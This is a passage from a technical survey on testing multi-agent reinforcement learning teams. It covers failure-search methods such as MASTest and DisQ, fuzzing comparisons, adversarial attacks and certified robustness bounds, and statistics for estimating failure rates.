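Ball position is a natural way to sort football situations, but a team can also fail in different ways from similar starts. MASTest looks for variety in how the agents behave. In *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) measure both the diversity of single agents' behaviour (individual diversity) and the diversity of their joint behaviour (team diversity).

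The two measures can give different results. Suppose three agents must each cover a different landmark. In one failed episode, agents 1 and 2 go to the same landmark, and in another, agents 2 and 3 do. The team makes the same mistake in both episodes, although the individual agents behave differently. Conversely, each agent may follow a route it has taken before, but the combination of routes may produce a new kind of collision.

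MASTest balances searching for new behaviour with searching for failures. It creates new test cases by changing actions at critical states, where a different action is likely to matter most. It then runs these test cases and compares simplified versions of their trajectories to judge how new the behaviour is.

Ma and colleagues compared it with other test methods in Coop Navi, a cooperative navigation task, and in StarCraft II.

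| Measure | Increase in Coop Navi | Increase in StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between failure scenarios | 30% to 104% | 74% to 370% |
| Number of failure patterns | 71% to 300% | 50% to 500% |

The ranges cover the different baselines. The large percentages may reflect small counts. For instance, a method that found six patterns when the baselines found between one and four would produce the StarCraft II range of 50% to 500%.

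MASTest interferes with the team to some extent, because it can force wrong actions. If an agent fails after a forced action, the episode shows that the team could not recover from that action, but not that the team would have made the mistake itself. To distinguish the two, a tester can restart from the state just after the forced action and check whether the team can reach that state on its own.

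### DisQ: looking for agents that disagree

MADRID and MASTest both have to run an episode to find out whether a situation is interesting. Gross and colleagues designed DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values", to discard unpromising starting situations without running them. It uses several agents' estimates of the same future reward, which only a team can provide. Because the agents share a reward, their estimates should be similar.

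For each agent i, DisQ takes the value of the action that looks best from the agent's own observation oᵢ:

Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) = max over a of Qᵢ(oᵢ, a).

It then adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ(s)|, summed over all pairs i < j.

DisQ runs episodes only from starting states with a Q-value gap, meaning that D(s) is greater than a threshold λ. Suppose one agent's predicted return is 100 and its teammate's is 20. D(s) is then 80, so DisQ would run the episode if λ were 30. If the teammate's predicted return were 85, D(s) would be 15 and DisQ would skip the episode.

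Gross and colleagues set λ to the 0.9 quantile of D, recorded at the start of 25 ordinary episodes, so about 10% of random starts should have a gap. With so few episodes, the threshold is imprecise. In a resampling check, the share of starts selected averaged 12.8% and usually lay between 4% and 25%. The calibration episodes count towards the test budget but aren't necessary, because D depends only on the starting state and a tester could calculate it for thousands of starts with almost no computation.

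DisQ can filter starts from any source. The table shows the results for Speaker Listener, where one agent sees the goal but can't move, and the other must reach it using the first agent's messages. Gross and colleagues trained these two agents separately, which they call decentralised training. Each cell gives the number of failures and the number of episodes run.

| Source of starting states | Without DisQ | With DisQ |
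|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,250 in 25,000 (5.0%) | 491 in 4,310 (11.4%) |
| Genetic search | 2,691 in 25,000 (10.8%) | 1,008 in 4,444 (22.7%) |

The genetic search with DisQ found almost as many failures as random testing in less than a fifth of the episodes. Random testing's 5% failure rate follows from the definition of failure, so the methods are better compared by how much they raise that rate. DisQ and the genetic search each roughly doubled it alone, and together they more than quadrupled it. The genetic search without DisQ found the most failures, so it may be the better choice when it is easy to run many episodes.

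It is less clear what these failures show about coordination. The listener ended nearest to a wrong landmark in 99% of failed episodes, but also in 64% of the episodes that passed. The standard version of this task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the messages would end nearest to a wrong one about two thirds of the time. The team seems to have learned little useful communication, and most of its failures may be episodes in which the listener started far from the goal.

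#### Where DisQ does not help

Gross and colleagues tested 16 combinations of task, team size and training method. DisQ significantly raised the failure rate of random testing in 10 of them, and raised that of the genetic search in only 8. The table shows some cases where DisQ did badly, along with one later training stage for comparison. "Centralised" means all agents share one network. The figures are percentages of episodes that failed.

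| Team | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, centralised | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, centralised, 10 million training steps | 5.0 | 2.7 | 30.2 | 19.9 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, decentralised, 4,000 training steps | 5.0 | 5.2 | 25.6 | 12.8 |
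| Simple Spread, 2 agents, decentralised, 32,000 training steps | 5.0 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.7 |

In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. The wizard has little to do at first, and the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variance in return, so no method that selects starting positions could do much better than chance at finding failures.

In Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, DisQ made the search worse. The genetic search assigns the worst possible fitness to any start without a gap, so it discarded many starts that would have led to failures.

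For partly trained policies, the Q-values are still poor estimates of the return, so disagreement between them means little. With separate networks, DisQ began to help the genetic search after about 8,000 training steps. With a shared network, it raised the failure rate at the earliest stage tested and for the fully trained policy (100 million steps), but at none of the five stages in between.

DisQ also needs a separate value estimate from each agent. MAPPO normally trains one critic for all agents, so DisQ has no separate estimates to compare. Each MADDPG agent has its own critic, but that critic evaluates the actions of the whole team, so DisQ would need a different formula. VDN's agents have separate value functions, but only their sum has to match the team's return. Adding 50 to one agent's values and subtracting 50 from another's would create a large gap between them without changing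 the sum or any decision.

#### Disagreement is not the same as miscoordination

Agents can agree on the expected return and still choose incompatible actions. In the lifting task, suppose robots 2 and 3 both wait because each expects the other to lift. Both expect a return of 10, so there is no gap between their estimates, but the crate stays on the floor.

Agents can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. If robot 1 detects that its own motor is dead, it expects a return of 0, while the others can't detect the fault and expect close to 10. The gap correctly predicts a failure, but no policy could have prevented it.

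Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 random episodes for each of four teams and checked every step to see how often failures come with a gap.

| Team | Gap at the start | Gap only later | No gap at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, decentralised | 22% | 60% | 18% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, centralised | 16% | 10% | 74% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralised | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 11% | 4% | 85% |

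For the first team, monitoring the gap throughout each episode would catch 82% of failures but would also trigger an alarm in 38% of successful episodes. Only about 6% of episodes failed, so roughly one alarm in eight would be correct. For the two centralised teams, a gap was about as common in successful episodes as in failed ones, so monitoring would not help.

A larger gap between the agents' estimates can still help decide which starts to run first. In Simple Spread with two agents, the average return of randomly drawn starts fell almost steadily as Gross and colleagues raised the threshold. But the gap can be small even when both estimates are far off. In one example, two agents disagreed by 4.5 points, just above the threshold of 3.79. Both predicted a return of around −40, and the actual return was −83. Discounting may explain some of the shortfall, but the estimates were much closer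 to each other than to the result.

### What single-agent fuzzing adds

Fuzz testing runs large numbers of generated inputs through a system to make it fail. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzz testers with random testing. It covers only single agents, but it gives all methods the same time limit and includes a proper random baseline, which many studies of new testers omit.

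The tasks were MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill; BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The table shows the number of crashes (any failure at the task) found in 12 hours, averaged over five runs. The number of kinds of crash comes from grouping similar trajectories.

| Tester | MountainCar: crashes | BipedalWalker: crashes | BipedalWalker: kinds | CARLA: crashes | CARLA: kinds |
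|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, mainly because it was fast. On BipedalWalker, it ran more than three times as many cases in 12 hours as QDFuzz, which keeps an archive of varied cases much as MADRID does. Random testing found more crashes in total, although only 1.8% of its cases led to a crash, compared with 5.6% for QDFuzz.

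A tester's speed matters less when the simulator is slow. In CARLA, every tester ran only about 2,000 cases, and random testing fell to fourth place. Many multi-agent simulators are also slow, which favours methods that find more failures per episode. A study should report failures both per episode and per hour, because the two measures can rank testers differently.

Complicated guidance does not always improve testing. The original MDPFuzz favours starting states that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) removed this feature and found that the simpler tester did better with fewer resources in three of the four original use cases, and also did better in three new ones. Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of these findings.

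The number of failures found can also trade off against their variety. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but of only two kinds, while G-Model found two thirds as many crashes, of about ten kinds. On BipedalWalker, however, random testing and QDFuzz each found many crashes of many kinds. The CARLA counts for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz varied widely between runs.

Variety matters especially if developers want to retrain the policy. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz found by far the fewest crashes, but they came from the widest range of starting conditions. Retraining on those crashes reduced the number each of the six testers found afterwards by 2% to 80%. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes reduced QDFuzz's count by 42% but raised MDPFuzz's by 31%.

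The starting conditions that led to crashes also differed almost entirely from one tester to another. A team that passes one search may therefore fail another, and running two different testers for six hours each could find more failures than running one for twelve.

### Was the situation solvable?

A failure counts against a policy only if the situation was solvable, meaning that some policy could have succeeded from the same start. Searching for failures makes unsolvable situations more likely because it pushes towards extremes. For example, a search that can move obstacles may block the only exit.

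#### Checking with a second policy

Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task from the same start. For this check, they used the most reliable policies they had, which failed in 0% of random tests on MountainCar and BipedalWalker and in 2.5% on CARLA.

This check removes impossible cases, but also possible ones that the second policy can't solve. The 2.5% failure rate comes from random situations and may be much higher in the difficult ones that a search selects, so the remaining count is likely too low.

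The loss is greatest when the two policies share a weakness. In Go, variants of the ring trick beat both retrained versions of KataGo and a program with a different type of network. If one of these programs had been used to check another, many positions that a human player could have won might have looked hopeless.

MADRID's reference policies provide a similar check. If a reference policy reliably does better than TiZero from the same position, TiZero's result was avoidable. Using 51 references instead of one reduces the chance of a shared weakness, but 48 of them come from TiZero's own training run and may share TiZero's weaknesses.

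Gross and colleagues did not check whether another team could do better from the starts that DisQ selected. In their own tests on Simple Spread with two agents, the separately trained team did much better on average than the team with a shared network. Running the better team from the starts where the weaker team failed would show how many of those failures were avoidable.

#### Reusable test suites

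A developer who trains many policies can check the test cases once and then reuse them. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* presents a method called MPTCS, which runs every candidate case with a set of m policies and scores its difficulty as

difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail on x) / m,

or 0 if all of them fail. A high score means that most policies fail but at least one succeeds. To keep the suite varied, MPTCS sorts cases by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are, and keeps only the hardest case in each group.

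The same score would work for whole teams. In the cross-play example, robots 1 and 2 lift in team A, robots 1 and 3 lift in team B, and all three lift in team C. If robot 3 has a dead motor, only team B fails, so the difficulty score is 1/3. If robot 1 has a dead motor, all three teams fail and the score is 0, which correctly excludes an impossible case.

The tests of MPTCS used single agents in four small Atari-style games, with failure defined as the game ending within ten steps. Other policies could solve 89% of the failures that MDPFuzz generated for one policy in Seaquest, but only 38% in Space Invaders. The paper suggests that many of the rest were impossible. Without the comparison to other policies, more than half of the Space Invaders failures might have counted against the policy unfairly.

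Suites chosen with 15 policies were also harder for 20 other policies than suites based on one policy's failures. With MDPFuzz as the source, the average failure rate was 5 to 17 percentage points higher, depending on the game. The amount of testing grows in proportion to the number of policies, but each added policy improves the suite less. The highest possible difficulty is 0.8 with 5 policies, 0.9 with 10, and 0.95 with 20.

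A reusable suite contains cases that expose weaknesses many policies share, so it can miss a fault that only a new policy has. It also leaves out any solvable case that every policy in the original set failed. The policies in these tests all came from the same algorithm and training script, which makes shared weaknesses more likely. If developers train on the suite, a good score may show only that the policy has learned those cases. Testing a new policy therefore still requires a new search for its failures.

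The suite also fixes the random events in each case, so every policy faces the same test. This makes comparisons fair, but a policy may pass only because those events suited it. Rerunning the case with other random events would show whether the case is usually solvable or only occasionally.

#### Solvable by whom, and from where?

Teams complicate the question because each agent sees only part of the environment. A planner that sees the whole state may find a sequence of joint actions that succeeds, but the agents may lack the information to choose them. For example, if two robots approach a blind corner from opposite sides, a planner can stop one of them, but the robots may have no way to know that the other is coming. The reference team should therefore have the same observations and communication channels as the team under test.

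The tester must also decide which agents the reference replaces. If the reference replaces the whole team and succeeds, this shows that some team could have succeeded. If the developer can change only one robot, the tester needs to check whether a different policy for that robot would succeed with the existing teammates.

A solvable situation may never occur in a match. MADRID places footballers anywhere on the pitch, including in arrangements that no match would produce. A reference policy can show that TiZero should have done better from such a position, but not that TiZero will ever be in it. One remedy is to start the search from states recorded in real or simulated matches and limit how far it can move the players. This makes the failures more realistic, but prevents the search from finding rare situations that the recordings lack.

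## How much does a good score prove?

Zhou and Liu tested one QMIX team of eight Marines against two adversaries that could each perturb two units per step. The team won every game against ATLA, a learned adversary, but only 29% against RTCA, which picks new units to attack at every step. The policies and the limit on perturbation size were the same in both tests, so the perfect score reflected the weakness of ATLA's search. Another 10,000 games against ATLA would have measured the win rate more precisely, but it would still have overstated the team's robustness.

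A good score can mislead in two ways. The search may have missed the most damaging perturbations, which calls for better attacks or a proof. The test may also have included too few episodes to measure the score accurately, in which case more are needed.

### Upper and lower bounds

An attack finds one perturbation û in the perturbation set Δ, and the worst perturbation in that set does at least as much damage. The attack's result is therefore an upper bound on worst-case performance. A certificate L provides a lower bound:

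L ≤ min over u in Δ of J(π, u) ≤ J(π, û).

ATLA's result shows that the Marines' worst-case win rate is at most 100%, which was certain before the test. RTCA's result lowers that upper bound to 29%, subject to sampling error. Neither result shows that the team would win any games against the best possible attack.

A tester who runs several attacks should use the lowest score, and the attacks should be of different kinds. When Ahmed started the PGD attack from five random points instead of one, the success rate of the path-finding policies fell by only 3 to 8 percentage points, much less than the 70-point gap between PGD and the single-step test described earlier.

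At least one adversary should also be adaptive, meaning that it trains against the finished policy. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained agents to withstand two learned adversaries that falsified messages, then trained new adversaries against those agents. The agents were no more robust than ordinary agents. Under the strongest attacks, both kinds sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

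Testers should report how each adversary was trained and how many adversaries, restarts and settings they tried. A plot of the score against search effort is also useful. If the score is still falling when the search ends, the upper bound is probably loose. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the search may be stuck.

The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low, for the same reason that MADRID's regret estimates tend to be too high. A tester should therefore rerun the strongest attack with new random seeds and report the new score.

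### Lower bounds from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing began as a way to certify image classifiers. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to teams. Each agent runs its frozen network on many copies of its observation, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and takes the action that comes up most often. No observation error with an L2 size of up to dₙ can change agent n's action, where

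dₙ = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here p_A is a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most frequent action, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33.

The formula works because the noisy copies of a true observation and those of a slightly false one largely overlap. An error of size r can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ each, so the runner-up can overtake the most frequent action only if r is larger than dₙ.

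Suppose the three robots in the lifting task use σ = 0.1. With only two actions, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

| Robot | Lower bound on the probability of "lift" | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.233 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.128 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.025 |

Mu and colleagues define the team's radius as the smallest of the agents' radii, which here is 0.025. But the crate rises as long as robots 1 and 2 both lift, so the team keeps its reward of 10 for errors of up to 0.128 in each robot's observation. Certifying every action can therefore greatly understate the robustness of a team with spare members.

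To certify the reward itself, Mu and colleagues search a tree of possible episodes. When they cannot certify an agent's action, the search follows both its most frequent and second most frequent actions. The lowest total reward on any branch is a lower bound on the team's reward. An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case reward. For two VDN agents in the game Checkers, with errors of up to 0.031, the lower bound was 79.84 and the team also scored 79.84 under a PGD attack, so the two bounds matched. For four VDN agents in the game Switch, with errors of up to 0.036, the lower bound was 14 and the team scored 14.4 under attack.

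A team can have a large radius and still perform poorly. The QMIX team in Switch behaved stably, with a radius of 0.038, but its performance was poor, with both bounds at −20.

These radii are also small compared with the errors in most attack tests. Lin and colleagues attacked a Stalker with 96 features. An L2 error of 0.038 spread evenly over those features changes each by about 0.004, while Zhou and Liu allowed changes of 0.1.

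#### Many certificates in one episode

Each of these certificates relies on sampling and has a small chance of being wrong. Four agents acting for 50 steps need 200 certificates. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 87% chance that at least one is.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error by 200, which reduces the certified radius only slightly when the agents' decisions are clear. If all 10,000 noisy copies produce the same action, the largest certifiable radius falls from 3.31σ to 3.09σ. Mu and colleagues consider this kind of correction too conservative for certifying the actions at each step. They use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong certificates rather than the chance that any certificate is wrong.

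They also multiply each agent's p-value by an estimate of how much its action contributes to the team's reward. This is hard to justify statistically, because the estimate depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 100 could change which agents pass, even though their behaviour would be the same. The resulting radius covers only the agents that pass.

#### Certifying the expected return

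Other methods certify the expected return of a whole episode without certifying each action. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper on single agents, introduced a certificate of this kind and named multi-agent settings as future work. *CROP* (2021) gives a simple version of the bound:

L = F̃ − R√(ln(1/α) / 2m) − (R/σ)√(2/π) ε√H.

F̃ is the average return over m noisy episodes, R is the range of possible returns, α is the permitted chance of error, ε is the largest L2 error per step and H is the number of steps. The second term allows for sampling error and the third for the perturbation.

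Suppose a policy averages 19 on a scale from 0 to 20 over 10,000 noisy episodes of 50 steps, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The sampling term is only 0.24. For ε = 0.001, the perturbation term is 1.13 and the certified return is 17.6. For ε = 0.01, the certified return is 7.5. For ε above about 0.017, it falls below 0, the lowest possible return, so the guarantee is uninformative. More episodes would barely raise the certified return, because they shrink only the sampling term.

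*ReCePS* (2023) calculates tighter bounds by convex optimisation and extends them to other norms and to perturbed actions. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, build on it to certify a measure that penalises bad episodes more heavily:

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

where R is now the return of an episode. With β = −1, a policy that earns 9 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth scores 2.3, while one that always earns 7 scores 7. In their single-agent experiments, training with some aversion to risk usually raised the certified bound, especially for larger budgets, while too much lowered it.

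#### What smoothing costs

Smoothing requires many runs of the network for every decision. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) calls 10,000 noisy copies per decision impractical and uses 100. Using fewer copies reduces the largest radius a tester can certify. At 99% confidence, that maximum is 3.31σ with 10,000 copies and 1.70σ with 100, even if every copy produces the same action.

Smoothing can also lower nominal performance, because the agents act on noisy observations. Two of Ahmed's path-finding policies succeeded more than 95% of the time without smoothing. With smoothing at σ = 0.1, every policy succeeded about 65% of the time. Ahmed therefore recommends deploying the policy without smoothing, but notes that the certificate then does not apply. A smoothed policy needs its own nominal test, because smoothing changes how the agents choose actions even though it leaves the weights unchanged.

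Training for a larger certified radius can produce a policy that scores well but often fails at its task. One of Ahmed's policies, trained to imitate a robust policy while increasing its certified radius, had the highest average radius, 0.207, close to the maximum of 0.22 possible with 500 noisy copies per decision. But it succeeded only 57.5% of the time without smoothing or perturbation.

### Outvoting false messages

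A limit on the size of an error offers little protection against a hostile sender, who can replace a message entirely. The defence by Sun and colleagues limits the number of false messages instead. In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages, and fewer than half of them may be false. The method works as follows:

1. Train each agent to act on k randomly chosen messages.
2. During deployment, run its network on every possible set of k messages.
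3. Take the action with the most votes. If actions are continuous, take the median in each dimension.

With ten agents and k = 2, an agent has 9 messages and 36 possible pairs. If 2 messages are false, 21 pairs contain only true messages and 15 contain at least one false one. An action with more than 15 votes must therefore have at least one vote from a pair of true messages. The agent can check the vote count at every step without knowing which messages are false.

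The guarantee is only that some pair of true messages supports the action. Those messages may contain little useful information, and the attacker may still decide which of several supported actions the agent takes. The guaranteed reward is therefore the lowest the agent could earn when acting on random sets of true messages.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with nine agents collecting food and ten managing inventories. Rewards with one or two false messages were similar to those with none. With three, which exceeds the guarantee for k = 2, the defended agents still earned higher rewards than undefended ones. However, each vote uses only two messages, and a smaller k lowers the reward when all messages are true. Unlike smoothing, the method also requires special training, so a tester cannot add it to an existing policy.

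The defence depends on the messages overlapping in content. If only one teammate can see an obstacle, the other messages may outvote its warning. The defence also doesn't protect small teams. In the three-robot lifting team, each robot receives two messages, so one false message leaves no majority of true ones.

### Calculating probabilities from a model

Model checking can calculate the exact probability of an event without sampling episodes. Gross starts from a complete probabilistic model of a turn-based game and follows the frozen policies through every state they can reach. A standard tool then calculates the probability. In a game where three agents collect coins on a 4×4 grid, the probability of a collision was 36%. An estimate from 32 episodes would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

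The number of reachable states and the time needed to query the policies limit this method more than the number of agents does. Gross checked more than 100 agents in a simple gambling game with few states, but the check of a full battle between two Pokémon did not finish within 24 hours. The experiments also assume that every agent sees the whole state and always takes its most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends model checking to policies that choose actions at random.

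Policies with memory are harder to check because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on the history. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) samples possible memory states instead of listing them all. A classifier trained on states from the agents' experience filters out sampled states that could not occur.

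Filtering out impossible memory states makes sampling much more accurate. In a small single-agent navigation task, the exact rate of unsafe decisions was 1.44%. Sampling with the filter estimated it at 1.42%. Without the filter, the estimate was 23.87%, because most of the sampled memory states were impossible.

For two agents pushing a box on a 10×10 grid, the method estimated that the worse agent chose the wrong action in 1.18% of its possible memory states. At 99% confidence, the error in this estimate was at most 1.76 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.94%. These are percentages of memory states, not episodes, so they do not measure how often the team would fail in use.

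The table compares the guarantees for teams.

| Work | Largest team | What the guarantee covers | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | 4 agents in the main tests, 10 in extra tests | L2 errors of up to about 0.04 | 10,000 noisy copies per decision |
| Sun and colleagues | 10 agents | Any change to 2 of 9 messages | Each vote uses only 2 messages |
| Gross (2025) | 3 agents in the coin game, over 100 in the gambling game | Exact probabilities without perturbation | Needs a full model of the environment |
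| Marzari and Marchesini (2026) | 2 agents | Wrong actions without perturbation, to within about 2 points | Depends on the learned filter |
| Ahmed (2026) | 4 agents | Single decisions, for L2 errors of 0.14 on average | Success falls from 95% to about 65% |

None of these guarantees covers a team of eight whose observations can change by 0.1 per feature, the setting of the Marine tests. For such teams, attacks give an upper bound on worst-case performance, but there is no useful lower bound.

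### How many episodes are enough?

Even against a fixed adversary, a score from a few episodes leaves much uncertainty. If a team has a true failure rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 32 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 8.9%. A team that wins all 32 games could still lose about one game in eleven in the long run. To show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs 2,995 episodes without a failure, or about 4,740 episodes if one of them fails.

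The tester should choose the number of episodes in advance. Someone who keeps adding episodes until the result looks good enough will pass some unsafe teams by luck.

General formulas can require far more data than necessary. Marzari and Marchesini use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(2/δ) / (2e²) samples to estimate a rate to within e with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, that is about 1.8 million samples. The number is so large because the inequality covers every failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most. The exact calculation needs only 2,995 episodes because it uses the fact that no failures occurred.

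Comparisons between teams are even less certain. On the map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, with ATLA perturbing one unit, the QMIX team won 84% of its games and the VDN team 77%. These figures match 26 and 24 wins out of 31, although Zhou and Liu report 32 episodes, and no number of wins out of 32 rounds to 77%. The 95% confidence intervals are 67% to 93% for QMIX and 60% to 89% for VDN. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.75, so the data provide no evidence that either team is better. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 500 games per team.

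By contrast, the gap between 100% against ATLA and 29% against RTCA is far too large to be due to chance, even with a small sample.

All these calculations apply only to episodes drawn in the same way as the test episodes. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such bounds to new tasks, but only to tasks from the same distribution as the tested ones.

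### Episodes, agents and training runs

A tester needs many episodes to measure one frozen team, but many separately trained teams to find out whether a training method produces robust teams. This is because luck in training affects every episode that a team plays.

In Ahmed's results, three runs of the best training method had success rates of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% in their worst tests. These runs give a 95% interval for the method's average of about 63% to 92%. Even this interval may be too narrow, because all three runs started from the same partly trained policy, so it leaves out variation from the earlier stages of training.

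More episodes cannot make up for too few runs. Suppose true performance varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and results vary between episodes with one of 40. The standard error of the method's average is

√(6²/K + 40²/(Kn)),

where K is the number of runs and n the number of episodes per run. With 3,000 episodes in total, it is 3.5 points for three runs of 1,000 episodes and 2.0 points for ten runs of 300.

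Agents in the same episode are not independent samples either. Ahmed ran 30 episodes with four agents each for every perturbation setting, which gives 120 outcomes per setting. But if one robot blocks an aisle, several robots may fail together. Treating the 120 outcomes as independent would make the result look more precise than it is, so the tester should calculate one score per episode and use those 30 scores.

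Ahmed gave every policy the same starting states and random seeds. A tester can then compare the policies episode by episode, which removes some of the variation due to easy and hard starts.

### Estimating rare failures

If a team fails once in 100,000 episodes, random testing would need about 300,000 clean episodes just to show that the rate is no higher than that. Importance sampling needs fewer. It runs more episodes in situations where failure seems likely, then corrects for having chosen them too often:

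p̂ = (1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ).

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the team fails in situation xᵢ and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of the situation in ordinary use, and G is its probability in the test.

For example, suppose two warehouse robots meet head-on in 1% of episodes, fail in 10% of those meetings and never fail otherwise. The true failure rate is one in a thousand, so 2,000 random episodes would produce about two failures. If the tester makes half of the 2,000 episodes head-on meetings, about 100 will fail. The tester weights each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 2,000, or one in a thousand. The standard error is about a seventh of what 2,000 random episodes would give, and random testing would need more than 100,000 episodes to match it.

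If the test never includes situations that the tester considers safe, the estimate will miss any failures they cause. If it includes them very rarely, a single failure among them will have a huge weight and make the estimate unstable. If a genetic search or a filter such as DisQ supplies the situations, the tester has to know how likely the test was to include each one and to sample some of those that the search or filter rejected.

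A very reliable policy rarely fails, so testers have few examples to show them where to look for other failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by learning from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. The method predicts which situations are dangerous, tests those more often, and uses importance sampling to correct the estimated failure rate for the extra tests. In simulated driving and humanoid control, it found failures and estimated their rate orders of magnitude faster than random testing. It works best when the final policy fails in similar ways to its weaker versions, so a new kind of failure could still be hard to find.

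Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely path to a failure. A learning algorithm controls disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances, so a series of ordinary gusts that causes a collision scores higher than a freak storm that also causes one. The method finds a plausible failure but doesn't estimate the failure rate. Testers can use that failure to decide where to concentrate importance sampling.

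### Comparing search methods

Search methods also depend on luck, so one run of each is not enough to compare them. In their tests of DisQ, Gross and colleagues ran every method 25 times on each team. They treated each run as one data point because episodes in the same run are not independent.

For average rewards, their analysis has three parts:

- **A rank test.** The Mann-Whitney U test checks whether one method's runs tend to score higher than another's, without assuming a normal distribution.
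- **An effect size.** The Vargha-Delaney statistic Â₁₂ is the probability that a random run of one method scores higher than a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Since lower rewards mean a more damaging test, a value of 0.04 means that the new method did more damage in about 96% of such pairs.
- **Corrected p-values.** The Holm-Bonferroni procedure compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that is too large.

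Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.200. Without a correction, the first two are significant at the 0.05 level. Under the Holm-Bonferroni procedure, only the first is significant, because 0.012 is below its threshold of 0.0167 but 0.030 is above its threshold of 0.025.

Gross and colleagues are less careful with failure counts. They pool the episodes from all 25 runs and apply Fisher's exact test, which assumes that the episodes are independent. If one run of a genetic search finds a weakness and then produces 100 similar cases, the test treats them as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Some of the p-values for differences in failure rates may therefore be too small. Using the Mann-Whitney test to compare the failure rates of individual runs would avoid the problem.

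All 25 runs also test the same frozen team. They can show that one search method reliably finds more failures in that team, but not that it would do so in a team from another training run. To support a general claim about search methods, the tester has to repeat the comparison on several separately trained teams.

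## Does robustness to one perturbation carry over to another?

A team can be robust to one kind of perturbation but not to another. Suppose robots 1 and 2 in the lifting task always lift, robot 3 always waits, and all three ignore their cameras. No observation error can lower this team's return of 10, but a dead motor in robot 2 lowers it to 0, even though robot 3 could have taken over. If trained policies often behave like this, a tester needs a separate test for every kind of perturbation the team may face, whereas a few tests are enough if robustness usually carries over.

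The largest study of this question is by Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), who defined robustness and resilience as separate expected returns. They trained teams on 18 tasks from four environments, using MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that always gives each agent its own network.

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents control |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | two hands that push, catch, turn or stack objects |
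| Quadrotors | 6 | drones that fly in formation, swap places or avoid obstacles |
| Traffic | 3 | signals on a 5×5 street grid, or the speeds of vehicles in a line |
| Voltage control | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar power inverters on a grid |

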